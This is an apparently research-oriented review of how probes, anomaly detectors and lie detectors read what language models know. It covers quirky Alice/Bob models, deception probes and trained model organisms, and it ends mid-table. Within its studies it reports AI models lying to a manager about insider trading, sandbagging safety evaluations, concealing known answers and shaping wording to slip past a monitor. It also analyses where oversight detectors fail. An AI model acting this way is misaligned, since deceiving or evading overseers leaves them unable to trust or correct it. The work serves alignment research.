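A probe can also fit the labels by computing the answer from the question. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) had Gemma 2 2B add three-digit numbers and fitted probes to its activations at the equals sign. Several kinds of probe recovered the first digit of the correct sum with more than 90% accuracy on a set of problems, about half of which the model got wrong. The model may have represented the right answer without giving it, or the probes may have learned to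 compute the sum from the activations encoding the two numbers.

A small probe can learn to add. If it did the addition itself, its success on easy sums would be no evidence that it could find a flaw in a long program, because it can't check the program unless the model has already done most of the necessary computation.

Sun and colleagues could read individual digits of the two numbers at layer 5 with 88% to 100% accuracy, but they could read the sum only in much deeper layers. This suggests that the probes relied on the model's own calculation, though a probe might be able to read every digit but not combine them. Sun and colleagues cautiously conclude that the probes refined partial and noisy information about the answer. Probes fitted on bare sums also detected errors in the addition steps of word problems with over 80% accuracy.

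### Linear separation without a linear encoding

A probe can be accurate even when the model has no dedicated direction for the property. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) fed two hidden quantities through a network with random, untrained weights. With about 100 output features, a linear probe recovered both quantities almost perfectly. The probe succeeded because a large enough set of arbitrary features can be combined to match almost any smooth target.

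One suggestion is to also predict the features from the quantities. The two quantities explained only about 20% of the variation in the random network's features, but 99% in a trained network with a penalty on large weights. The random network's probe also did worse outside its training range, except when the network was very wide.

This test is hard to apply to truth because a statement's activation also varies with its topic, wording and length. Truth would explain only a small share of the variation in activations even if the model had a dedicated direction for it. Kutluozen and colleagues also tested vision models, not language models.

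Conversely, a linear probe may be unable to read a concept reliably even when the model encodes every concept as a direction. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies superposition, where a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. Suppose a model adds (1, 0) to the activation if a program has a flaw, (0, 1) if it is in Python and (−2, 1) if it is long.

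| Program | Activation | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Source: Python | (0, 1) | No |
| Source: Python, flawed | (1, 1) | Yes |
| Source: Python, long | (−2, 2) | No |
| Target: long, flawed | (−1, 1) | Yes |

A probe that reads the first coordinate and sets its boundary at 0.5 classifies every source case correctly, but misses the flaw in the target. Labelling the target wouldn't help, because the flawless program at (0, 1) lies halfway between the two flawed ones, so no straight line can separate it from both. But all four activations are different, so a non-linear method could still identify which concepts are present.

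Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that if 100 of a million concepts are active at once, a non-linear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover them and a linear one about 20,000. Many language models have around 4,000. The non-linear method also requires the concepts' directions, and in their experiments sparse autoencoders, a common tool for finding these directions, often got them badly wrong.

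### Perfect aliasing

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) constructed a game where two interpretations of a probe match exactly on the source cases and are exact opposites on the target cases. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial, so a probe can't succeed just by recognising a letter.

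| Who asks | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

An overseer who trusts only honest behaviour would fit a probe on the ally trials. The labels for the secret bit and the prescribed answer are identical on these trials, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing, so a "truth probe" and a "prescribed-answer probe" fitted on them are the same probe. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for them must add up to 1.

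Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied on every rival trial. At the final layer, probes fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit on rival trials, across three training runs. Probes fitted on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the secret bit was still decodable. An overseer who had only the ally-trial probes could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model had learned to hide or erase the truth.

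The second set of probes had about twice as many training examples, so separating the two labels may not explain the whole improvement. The prompt also stated the bit, and the probes may have read a stored copy of it. In a version where the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers, a probe fitted on both kinds of trial did no better than chance through layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers. In this version, the model lied on only some of the rival trials.

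The aliased labels don't determine whether a probe will fail, or which way. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-fitted probes still had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. In another experiment, Jayabahu fitted two probes to the same Llama model under different system prompts and tested both under one of those prompts. Both were 100% accurate on ally trials, but their AUROCs on rival trials were 0.080 and 0.986. An overseer could not have worked out which probe to use from any check on the ally trials.

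### Source cases that separate the rivals

Negated statements stopped probes from confusing truth with polarity, and labelled rival trials stopped them from confusing the secret bit with the prescribed answer. Both fixes added labelled source cases where truth and its rival disagree.

More varied source cases may by chance include some where truth and a rival concept disagree, even if nobody has thought of that rival. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight published linear probes for truth, lies and deception. It finds that they differ most in the make-up of their training data, and notes that some training sets separate the intended concept from its rivals better than others. But even cases drawn from chemistry, history and arithmetic can't separate truth from "what a careful person would believe" if careful people labelled all of them correctly.

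An overseer can also deliberately choose cases where the truth differs from the alternative. Questions about popular misconceptions separate truth from common belief, but not from expert belief. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate the vault and try to fool an observer. The operator knows what happened, so the labels can be right even where the observer is wrong.

This rules out a reporter that imitates the observer, but not one that imitates an ideal observer who checks for every trick known to people. Such a reporter would fit all the operator's labels and still miss tampering based on physics that no human understands. AI assistants could help people understand more, but Christiano and colleagues argue that training may give a model some knowledge more efficiently than any process that also explains that knowledge to people.

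Developers have no labelled examples of deception from a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving. They can instruct the model to lie and train a probe on the resulting activations, but the probe may detect the instruction instead of the lie.

If the rivals fit every source case equally well, the overseer has to rely on the fitting method to select the right one. Christiano and colleagues consider penalising complicated reporters, because a translator doesn't need to contain a whole model of human reasoning. They object that translation could become more complicated as the model's concepts grow less like ours, while the human simulator would stay the same size. For a linear probe, the usual penalty on large weights favours whichever feature varies most, which was human belief in the diamond example.

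An overseer can still test for some rivals without knowing the correct answers. For example, the overseer could have Canavan and colleagues' professor endorse answers at random on hard questions too, and distrust the probe if its scores followed the endorsements. This only works for rivals that the overseer can think of and write into a prompt. It wouldn't work for a rival such as what the best-informed person would believe about a program that no person understands, because nobody can vary that belief at random.

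## Reading an answer the model knows but does not give

Most of the experiments so far change only one of difficulty, language or prompt. But an overseer could face a question that is harder than the source cases and that the model also answers wrongly. Mallen and colleagues tested probes in this situation. They finetuned each model to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared. They then fitted probes on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with "Bob".

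### Alice, Bob and twelve question sets

Five of the twelve question sets are arithmetic. The others cover capital cities, hemispheres, city populations, authors, science, sentiment and whether one sentence follows from another. In each case the model judges a proposed answer. In the addition set, Bob's rule raises the first digit of the sum by one:

| Proposed answer | Truth | Model's verdict with "Alice" | Model's verdict with "Bob" |
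|---|---|---|---|
| 21 + 34 = 55 | True | True | False |
| 21 + 34 = 65 | False | False | True |
| 21 + 34 = 56 | False | False | False |

The third row matters because Bob is right there. If he were always wrong, his verdict would be the opposite of the truth, and a probe for one would also be a probe for the other. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) faced this problem. They told Llama-3.1-8B to judge statements incorrectly, and its accuracy on simple affirmative ones fell from 97% to 10%. Linear probes fitted under that instruction still predicted its output, but they could have done so by detecting whether a statement was true and reversing the answer.

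Each question set has its own measure of difficulty. For example, sums of longer numbers count as harder, and so do population questions about smaller cities. Mallen and colleagues used the easiest quarter of Alice's questions as source cases and the hardest quarter of Bob's as target cases. They finetuned eight base models of up to 12 billion parameters separately on each question set, producing 96 quirky models.

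On Alice's questions, the labels fit the truth, what Alice would say and the model's upcoming output about equally well. A probe trained on those labels is therefore not guaranteed to follow the truth once Bob's name appears. Jayabahu later built this aliasing into a game.

### Seven probing methods and a rule for choosing the layer

The seven methods included logistic regression, difference in means and linear discriminant analysis, which corrects the difference in means for how the activations vary within each group:

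w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix within the groups, so a coordinate that varies a lot for reasons unrelated to the label gets less weight. Some probes read a single activation and others read a contrast pair. Two methods, contrast-consistent search and PCA on contrast pairs, used no labels.

Probes in the middle layers usually tracked the truth whichever name was in the prompt, while probes in later layers tended to follow the output. An overseer can't find the right layer by testing on Bob's hard questions, because that would require the missing labels. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the *earliest informative layer*, the first layer at which the probe performs at least 95% as well on source cases as it does at its best layer. Suppose a probe's AUROC on Alice's easy questions is 0.85 at layer 8, 0.97 at layer 12 and 0.99 at layer 20. The rule selects layer 12, which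 is further from the output than layer 20 but has a slightly lower score on the source cases.

But the earliest layer can be too early. For the probes that Poulis and colleagues fitted on simple statements about cities, the rule would have chosen layer 4 or earlier, well before the probes stopped classifying negated statements backwards. The rule guards against probes that follow the model's output, but it can still select a layer where the model has not finished the relevant computation.

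### Three quarters of the gap

To summarise the results, Mallen and colleagues used the performance gap recovered, which Burns and colleagues had introduced for weak-to-strong training, but with AUROC in place of accuracy. The floor is how well the model's own output tracks the truth on Bob's hard questions, and the ceiling is how well it does on Alice's. Logistic regression on contrast pairs was the best method. On average, the floor was 0.53, the ceiling 0.87 and this probe's AUROC 0.79:

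PGR = (0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) = 0.26 / 0.34 ≈ 0.76

Although the probe's training data included no hard questions and none of Bob's, it recovered about three quarters of what the model knew but didn't report. It recovered 89% when the source and target questions were equally difficult.

That is the best evidence so far for the second and fourth premises together. It is much weaker evidence about the first, because a ceiling of 0.87 means that the models could answer most of the "hard" questions when Alice's name was in the prompt.

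The average also combines very different cases. On some question sets the models barely learned Bob's errors, so the floor was close to the ceiling and there was little to recover. If the floor is 0.83 and the ceiling 0.87, a probe with an AUROC of 0.85 has a PGR of 0.5, and one with 0.80 has a PGR of −0.75. Even a probe that only copies the model's output would have a respectable AUROC on these sets. The figures also varied with how the models were made, including the variety of the prompts and whether Mallen and colleagues finetuned all the weights or only a small set of added ones.

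An overseer can fit label-free probes on all the data, including Bob's hard questions, but surprisingly, this made them perform worse than fitting them on Alice's questions alone. A likely reason is that the truth and the model's upcoming output match on Alice's questions but differ on many pairs in the full data. Both are logically consistent, so nothing in the method favors one over the other. Canavan and colleagues later found the same weakness in a wider range of tasks.

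Bob's rule for addition may also make the correct answer easier for a probe to find than it would be with natural errors. The simplest way to produce Bob's answer is to compute the correct sum and then raise the first digit, and a model that does this must represent the correct sum somewhere in its activations. With a natural error, such as judging a city's population by how familiar its name is, a model could reach the wrong answer without ever representing the right one.

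### Distance from trusted easy cases

Mallen and colleagues also tried mechanistic anomaly detection. This method flags cases where a model seems to reach its output in an unusual way, rather than looking for the truth. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the group behind the diamond example. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes it as a way to recognise when the model is predicting camera tampering.

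EleutherAI's *mad research update*, from the research group where Mallen and colleagues did this work, describes the original detector. It has four steps:

1. At each layer, fit a probe that predicts the model's output on Alice's easy questions.
2. For any question, collect the predictions from all the layers into one vector x.
3. Calculate the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these vectors over the trusted easy questions.
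4. Score a new question by its Mahalanobis distance from the trusted ones, d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the mean relative to how much the trusted cases vary in that direction. Suppose there are only two probes, one in a middle layer and one in a late layer. On trusted questions, each probe's output has mean 0 and variance 4, and the two outputs nearly always agree, with a covariance of 3.6.

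| Question | Middle probe | Late probe | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary easy question | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Bob: the output contradicts the middle layers | 2 | −2 | 4.5 |
| Alice: a hard question the model works out late | 0 | 2 | 2.3 |

The first two points are equally far from the mean by ordinary distance, but the second stands out because the two probes almost never disagree on trusted questions.

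The detector separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of about 0.95, and close to 0.99 where the models had learned Bob's errors well. An overseer could use such a score to decide which answers to check more closely, but the score doesn't identify the right answer or the reason a case is unusual. For example, the honest answer in the third row is more than twice as far from the mean as the ordinary one, just because the question is hard.

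This happens in real activations too. On the population questions, EleutherAI found that at layer 16 the direction of greatest variation separated Alice's questions from Bob's, and the second partly separated easy questions from hard ones. A detector can then still rank Bob's hard questions above Alice's, even if a threshold set on easy questions no longer works.

### When the trigger is more than one name

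The word "Alice" appeared in every trusted prompt and never in Bob's, so a detector could succeed by noticing that the name was missing. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) removed this shortcut in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They used 16 names for truthful contexts and 16 for untruthful ones. The trusted easy questions used four of the truthful names, and the hard test questions used the other twelve truthful names and twelve of the untruthful ones.

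Detection became harder on most question sets. The original detector got worse as well, although a good probe for the model's output ought to ignore the name. The simpler method of measuring Mahalanobis distance on the activations themselves had an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. Averages over all the detectors show how much depends on the task:

| Question set | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
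|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Llama learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name on the population and sentiment questions, so the detectors missed a real change in behaviour. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* calls the Llama models "unambiguously quirky" even where detection was poor, and says the group is giving the work lower priority.

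The detectors seem to have responded to the context, whether or not it led to an error. On Mistral, the AUROC for activations was 0.83 on questions where both kinds of character would give the same answer and 0.79 on questions where they would give different ones. A detector of false answers should have done better on the second group.

Johnston and colleagues could explain much of the variation by how far apart the two contexts lie in the activations:

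separation = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / total variance

No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. But calculating the ratio requires examples already marked as Bob's, and an overseer who had those could train a classifier on them instead.

A detector does somewhat better if it also sees the hard questions, without labels showing which are Bob's, because it can then look for directions in which they vary much more than the trusted questions do. This raised the average AUROC to 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. It probably works best when one kind of anomaly is common, as with Bob, because many different kinds wouldn't share a direction.

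The easy and hard science questions also differed in their labels. Over 99% of the easy ones were labeled "true", and over 99% of the hard ones were labeled "false", so even an honest "false" is anomalous to a detector trained on the easy ones.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) also use a trusted set. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how each one affects the likelihood of its answers on a new case and on the trusted cases. If these likelihoods rise and fall together, the answers probably depend on the same mechanisms. This avoids relying on distances between activations, which an attacker could learn to imitate. The method detected several kinds of backdoor (a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour) in language models with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The new case doesn't need a label,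 but Keenan and colleagues haven't shown that the method can tell a dishonest answer from an honest answer to a much harder question.

### Larger models and errors that nobody trained in

Changing "Bob" to "Alice" in the prompt gets the truth out of a quirky model with much less work than fitting a probe. It raises the average AUROC from 0.53 to 0.87, which beats the best probe. An overseer wouldn't normally know that such a switch exists, but prompting can be a strong competitor even without one. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The methods that worked best in all their settings wrote the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue, which needs no access to activations.

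Models can also fail to give an answer they know even when they haven't been trained to hide it. *Inside-Out* (2025) compares how well a model's internal state and its outputs rank possible answers to factual questions. On 9% of the questions it reports, the score based on the internal state ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate, although the model hadn't produced the right answer once in 1,000 attempts. So latent knowledge also occurs outside artificial setups like Alice and Bob. However, the score could only pick the right answer because someone had put it on the list of candidates, and for a question that nobody can answer, the list might not contain it.

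On some tasks, prompting a stronger model works about as well as probing a weaker one. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) reports that, on one kind of analogy, probes found information in open models that those models didn't use when prompted. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus scored 0.90 and 0.91 when prompted, about the same as the probes. On analogies between stories, probing and prompting the open models both scored about 0.35, while the best closed models reached 0.82. The open models apparently lacked the knowledge for these analogies, so the first premise fails there.

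These are failures of recall or attention, whereas Bob is closer to a role that the model plays. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) come closest to repeating the Bob experiment on a larger model, in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. They had Llama 3.3 70B speak as historical figures and tested it on false claims that each figure would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that the "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. They fitted truth probes on simple statements and rescaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

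| Training | Rise in the probe's score for the false claims | Claims the model defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

Ordinary finetuning made the model take on the figure's identity 98% of the time, but hardly changed how it represented the figure's false beliefs. This matches the results for Bob, and the model here is almost six times the size of the largest one Mallen and colleagues used. Character training, which also teaches the model to describe itself as the figure, made it defend the false claims far more often but moved the probe's score only a little further. How firmly a model defends a claim is therefore a poor guide to how its activations represent that claim.

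Emergent misalignment, in which finetuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave much more broadly, had a larger effect than role-play. False claims about historical atrocities moved more than a quarter of the way towards "true". The truth direction also changed, so that probes fitted before and after the finetuning had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58. Sturgeon and colleagues scored the misaligned model on a different set of claims, which may explain part of the difference from role-play. They also applied their probes to claims in the user's message, so they measured how the model represents what it reads, not whether its own answer is right. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model always knows the right answer when it gives a wrong one, even though it seems to in Bob's case.

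The other large difference between quirky models and the cases that worry overseers is what "hard" means. Bob applies his rule to easy and hard questions alike, whereas a model that conceals what it knows would do better to answer honestly wherever someone might check. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that earlier test models fall short, and offer one that reports the software flaws a weaker overseer could find but withholds those the overseer would miss.

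## Lie detectors applied to unfamiliar kinds of lie

A developer who needs examples of lies can tell a model to lie. Overseers worry more about lies a model tells without being asked, because of its training or to serve some goal. The quirky models were a simple case, trained to give false answers when Bob's name appeared. Researchers have studied lie detectors on a wider range of lies, usually by training a detector on one kind and testing it on others.

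### Why a label needs evidence of belief

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. A gold label shows whether the statement is false, but not what the model believes. In the paper's example, a model finetuned to claim that the sky is green might still believe that it is blue, in which case the model is lying. It might instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or have learned to produce the sentence as a reflex. The output is the same in all three cases.

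Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, say that a model has a belief to the extent that assuming so helps to predict its behaviour. A common test for lying is to ask a question neutrally, ask it again under pressure, and count a contradiction as a lie. But the pressure may change the belief itself. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, so "I am Qwen" would be an honest mistake.

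Lying and deception are also distinct. Smith and colleagues are mainly concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. A model could do that by leaving out an important fact, without saying anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, challenges the assumption that a detector of false statements also detects deception. Some lies also deceive nobody. EleutherAI describes a dataset that counts an answer as a lie even though the model first says that Ankara is in Turkey, then says it will answer deceptively and puts Ankara in Luxembourg.

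### A probe trained on instructions to deceive

The most hopeful result comes from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They worked with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and two sets of training data, one of which consisted of responses to simple roleplaying scenarios. The other used pairs of instructions. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how to build a probe from such pairs:

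1. Take a simple factual statement, for example about the size of the blue whale.
2. Insert it as the model's reply to two system prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one.
3. Record the activations over the reply, leaving out its last few tokens, so that the text doesn't yet reveal whether the statement is true.
4. Fit logistic regression to predict which prompt the model received.

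The reply is identical in both versions, so the probe can only use the differences that the system prompt causes in the activations. Natarajan and colleagues interpret these differences as an intention to deceive, but the probe could also be detecting the instruction itself.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested their probe on more realistic deception. In one scenario, the model plays a trading bot that can act on an illegal tip, and its manager later asks whether it had inside information. In another, the model deliberately does badly on safety evaluations. The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999 across the test sets. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. The trading scenario doesn't instruct the model to lie to the manager, so the probe can't have been detecting only such an instruction.

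Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues think the performance is not yet good enough for a robust defence. It also calls for caution because, as Smith and colleagues point out, the trading scenario gives the model an elaborate character to play. If the model treats the scenario as fiction, its lie to the manager may resemble the requested lies more than it resembles a lie it would tell a real overseer.

The other reason is how the threshold was set. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe, they could match the reported catch rate only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the harmless replies, but the probe judges a reply by its average score. For example, suppose 98 harmless replies have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0, and two have ten tokens each, all scoring 5. Only 0.2% of the tokens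 score 5, so the 99th percentile is 0. But a threshold of 0 flags both short replies, or 2% of all replies, twice the intended 1%. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive roleplaying responses, down from 96%. The correction leaves the AUROC unchanged.

The wording of the two system prompts also strongly affects how well a probe performs. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the prompts, the factual statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and no other factor accounted for more than 3%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the prompts accounted for 71.0%.

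With the original prompts, the Gemma probe averaged 0.689 across ten deception datasets. It reached 0.984 on a set where the prompt explicitly asks for lies, but only 0.374 on one where the model contradicts known facts under pressure. Probes trained on the datasets themselves scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations differed between honest and deceptive answers. These high scores may also mean that the answers in each dataset differ in some other way, such as style.

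### From prompted lies to trained ones

Cooney and colleagues made the most careful comparison between lies that a model was told to tell and lies that it learned to tell. For the first kind, they tested 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. Each model answered trivia questions under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

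For the second kind, they surveyed seven existing families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of them believe the opposite of what they say. So they trained 13 new ones from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One type believes that the user is a woman but, when asked directly, says that it has no information about the user's gender. When the user asks it to translate a sentence about being pleased into French, it reasons that the user is female and chooses the feminine form.

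Cooney and colleagues checked for the belief in two ways. They kept only answers where the model's written reasoning (chain of thought) showed the belief, and they tested whether the belief affected the model's behavior on tasks unlike the training data. The organisms with a gender secret acted on it in 60% of these tasks for one base model and 78% for the other. Even a perfect organism wouldn't reach 100%, because the tasks made the belief relevant without requiring it.

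They tested four detectors:

- an instruction-pair probe of the kind Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used;
- a follow-up probe, which reads the activation where the model answers "yes" or "no" to the question of whether it just lied;
- a classifier that asks 50 unrelated yes/no questions after the answer and uses the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no";
- a judge, which is another language model that reads the whole conversation, including the chain of thought.

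On prompted lies, all four detectors tended to do better with more capable models. The rank correlation between a detector's accuracy and the model's score on a general capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. Part of the judge's trend may reflect whether models write out their reasoning before they answer, because its four worst results came from older models that don't. The probes also don't follow the trend closely. The follow-up probe scored 0.73 on the most capable model, below its median of 0.82.

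On the trained organisms, the first three detectors did much worse. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing gives 0.5. The table gives medians, with prompted lies by the same Qwen models for comparison:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
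| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A probe with a balanced accuracy of 0.52 catches only 5% of lies if it wrongly flags 1% of honest answers. The instruction-pair probe still had an AUROC of 0.75, so much of its failure comes from setting the threshold on ordinary chat. Cooney and colleagues fitted each detector separately to each organism, so the failure can't be due to an outdated probe.

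However, this comparison changes both how the lies were induced and what they are about. The prompted lies are wrong answers to trivia questions, while the trained ones are mostly denials of the model's own knowledge or behaviour. To separate these two factors, Cooney and colleagues wrote the gender secret into the system prompt of an ordinary Qwen model. The instruction-pair probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.50, so it fails on this kind of lie whether the model is prompted or trained to tell it. The follow-up probe reached 0.85, which suggests that finetuning caused its decline. They ran this check on only one type of secret.

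The judge scored 0.82 on the trained organisms, but the design favours it, because every lie came with reasoning that revealed the model's belief and the judge reads that reasoning. This problem is hard to avoid, because labelling an answer as a lie requires establishing what the model believes, which is already a form of lie detection. The test set therefore contains only lies that some method can expose. Smith and colleagues add that a detector tested only on such lies might respond to the written plan to deceive, and fail on a model that doesn't write one.

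Lies that a model learns in real training may also resemble prompted lies less than the organisms' lies do. Cooney and colleagues made the organisms by prompting a model to behave in a certain way, lightly editing its outputs, and finetuning the model on them without the prompt. A lie that arose from reinforcement learning could look quite different in the activations.

### Detectors trained on half the kinds of lie

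Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested lie detectors on types of lie absent from their training. They built 12 settings in which models contradict their earlier answers. For example, a model plays a publicist and denies a client's conviction, claims it can't do something it can do, or gives up a correct answer to agree with the user. They then finetuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, training on half the types and testing on the other half.

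These detectors are models finetuned to judge lies themselves, not probes that read a model's activations. Their results are still relevant to probes, which also have to generalize from labelled lies of one type to lies of another. Finetuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar types. On new types it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting the model without finetuning. Most of the gain came within the first 400 examples, and further training didn't close the gap. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt and no finetuning.

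Reading the text also beat simple probes in a contest that EleutherAI entered in July 2026, where 19 teams tried to detect lies by three families of models. On the harder of two validation sets, the organisers' probes had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.71. EleutherAI's text-only method, which used a 9-billion-parameter judge, averaged 0.926 across both sets, and adding information from inside the model raised that to 0.945. EleutherAI later ran five of its own linear probes on many different deception datasets. Each probe worked very well on at least one dataset, but on at least one unfamiliar dataset it gave honest answers higher deception scores than deceptive ones.

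But text judges have a weakness on hard questions. EleutherAI collected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then paired each with the same reply, in which Gemma says it doesn't know. The reply contained no clue, yet three judges told the false denials from the true ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether a judge could answer the question itself predicted which denials were false even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. The judges were apparently treating a denial as false when they could answer the question themselves. That strategy doesn't help an overseer with questions the judge can't answer, where a probe would be most valuable.

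### Why detectors miss new kinds of lie

**Surface similarity.** A detector may learn what lies look like in a particular setting. Hopkins and colleagues found that training a detector on false claims of being unable to handle ASCII pictures carried over to deliberately bad chess, where the model also pretends to be less able than it is. Training on factual lies didn't carry over to roleplay. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, tested detectors that read only the text. These had learned to recognise which model wrote the text, so they caught 89% of deliberate underperformance when the honest and deceptive answers came from different models, but 2% when they came from the same model.

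In one setting that Hopkins and colleagues built, earlier examples teach a model that a star marks the correct option. The model then picks a starred wrong answer and justifies it from the content of the question, without mentioning the star. They label this as a lie about its reasoning. But the part of the computation that writes the explanation may have no information about the star's effect. In that case there is no knowledge to elicit, and the first premise of the argument for reuse fails. Models were better at spotting lies when asked about "the AI in this conversation" than about themselves, which fits this account but would also fit a model that stays in character when addressed directly. Hopkins and colleagues didn't examine the activations, so they can't say which explanation is right.

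A model can mislead people by reflex, without planning to, as a stick insect misleads predators. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Its rewards favoured some nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It might be planning to get past the monitor, which a detector of strategic deception should flag, or it might just have acquired a habit of harsher wording, which the detector should ignore. To tell these apart, Smith and colleagues suggest changing what the model believes about its situation and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match, since a habit would persist even when it no longer fooled anyone.

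**Wrong labels.** Hopkins and colleagues first labelled answers by whether they changed under pressure, then had GPT-5 review the labels with full information. The review changed about a quarter of the labels overall, and 46% of those for cases where a model favoured its own earlier statements.

Errors on this scale limit the score of even a perfect detector. If a share *a* of the answers labelled as lies are honest, and a share *b* of those labelled honest are lies, a detector that is always right will have a measured AUROC of

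1 − (a + b)/2

Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check the labels in an existing dataset. In that dataset, Llama-3.3-70B answers questions under a harmful framing, and a wrong answer counts as a lie. The checker disagreed with 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" labels. If the checker was always right, a perfect detector would score only 0.765 against the original labels.

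Wrong labels can also make a poor detector look good on familiar lies. If the labels count every change of mind as a lie, a detector that picks up changes of mind will score well on the type of lie it was trained on and badly on an unfamiliar type. So an AUROC of 0.95 on familiar types isn't evidence that the labels were right.

Cooney and colleagues had checked their organisms for beliefs and the probes still did badly, so reflexes and wrong labels probably explain less of what they found. Surface similarity has the broadest support, and it is consistent with the truthfulness spectrum that Ying and colleagues proposed, in which some directions track truth only within one domain.

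### Remedies, and the labels needed to choose them

If surface features are the problem, varying them in training should help. Kumar (2026) tested this in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, using Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Probes with an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data did far worse when the style of the text changed. Probes trained on several styles reached 0.979 to 0.983 on styles not used in training.

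Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, instead restrict what a probe can use. They took activations from Llama-3.1-8B on roleplayed deception and found the top 100 principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. They then fitted a probe on only a few of these components and tested it on the insider-trading and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) data from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. In one version, they added components one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved AUROC on the target data. In another, they had a language model read the roleplay examples at the two ends of each component, describe the contrast, and rate how well it should carry over to other settings.

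An overseer can use a remedy only if choosing it doesn't require labels for the unfamiliar lies:

| Remedy | AUROC before | AUROC after | Labels used to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
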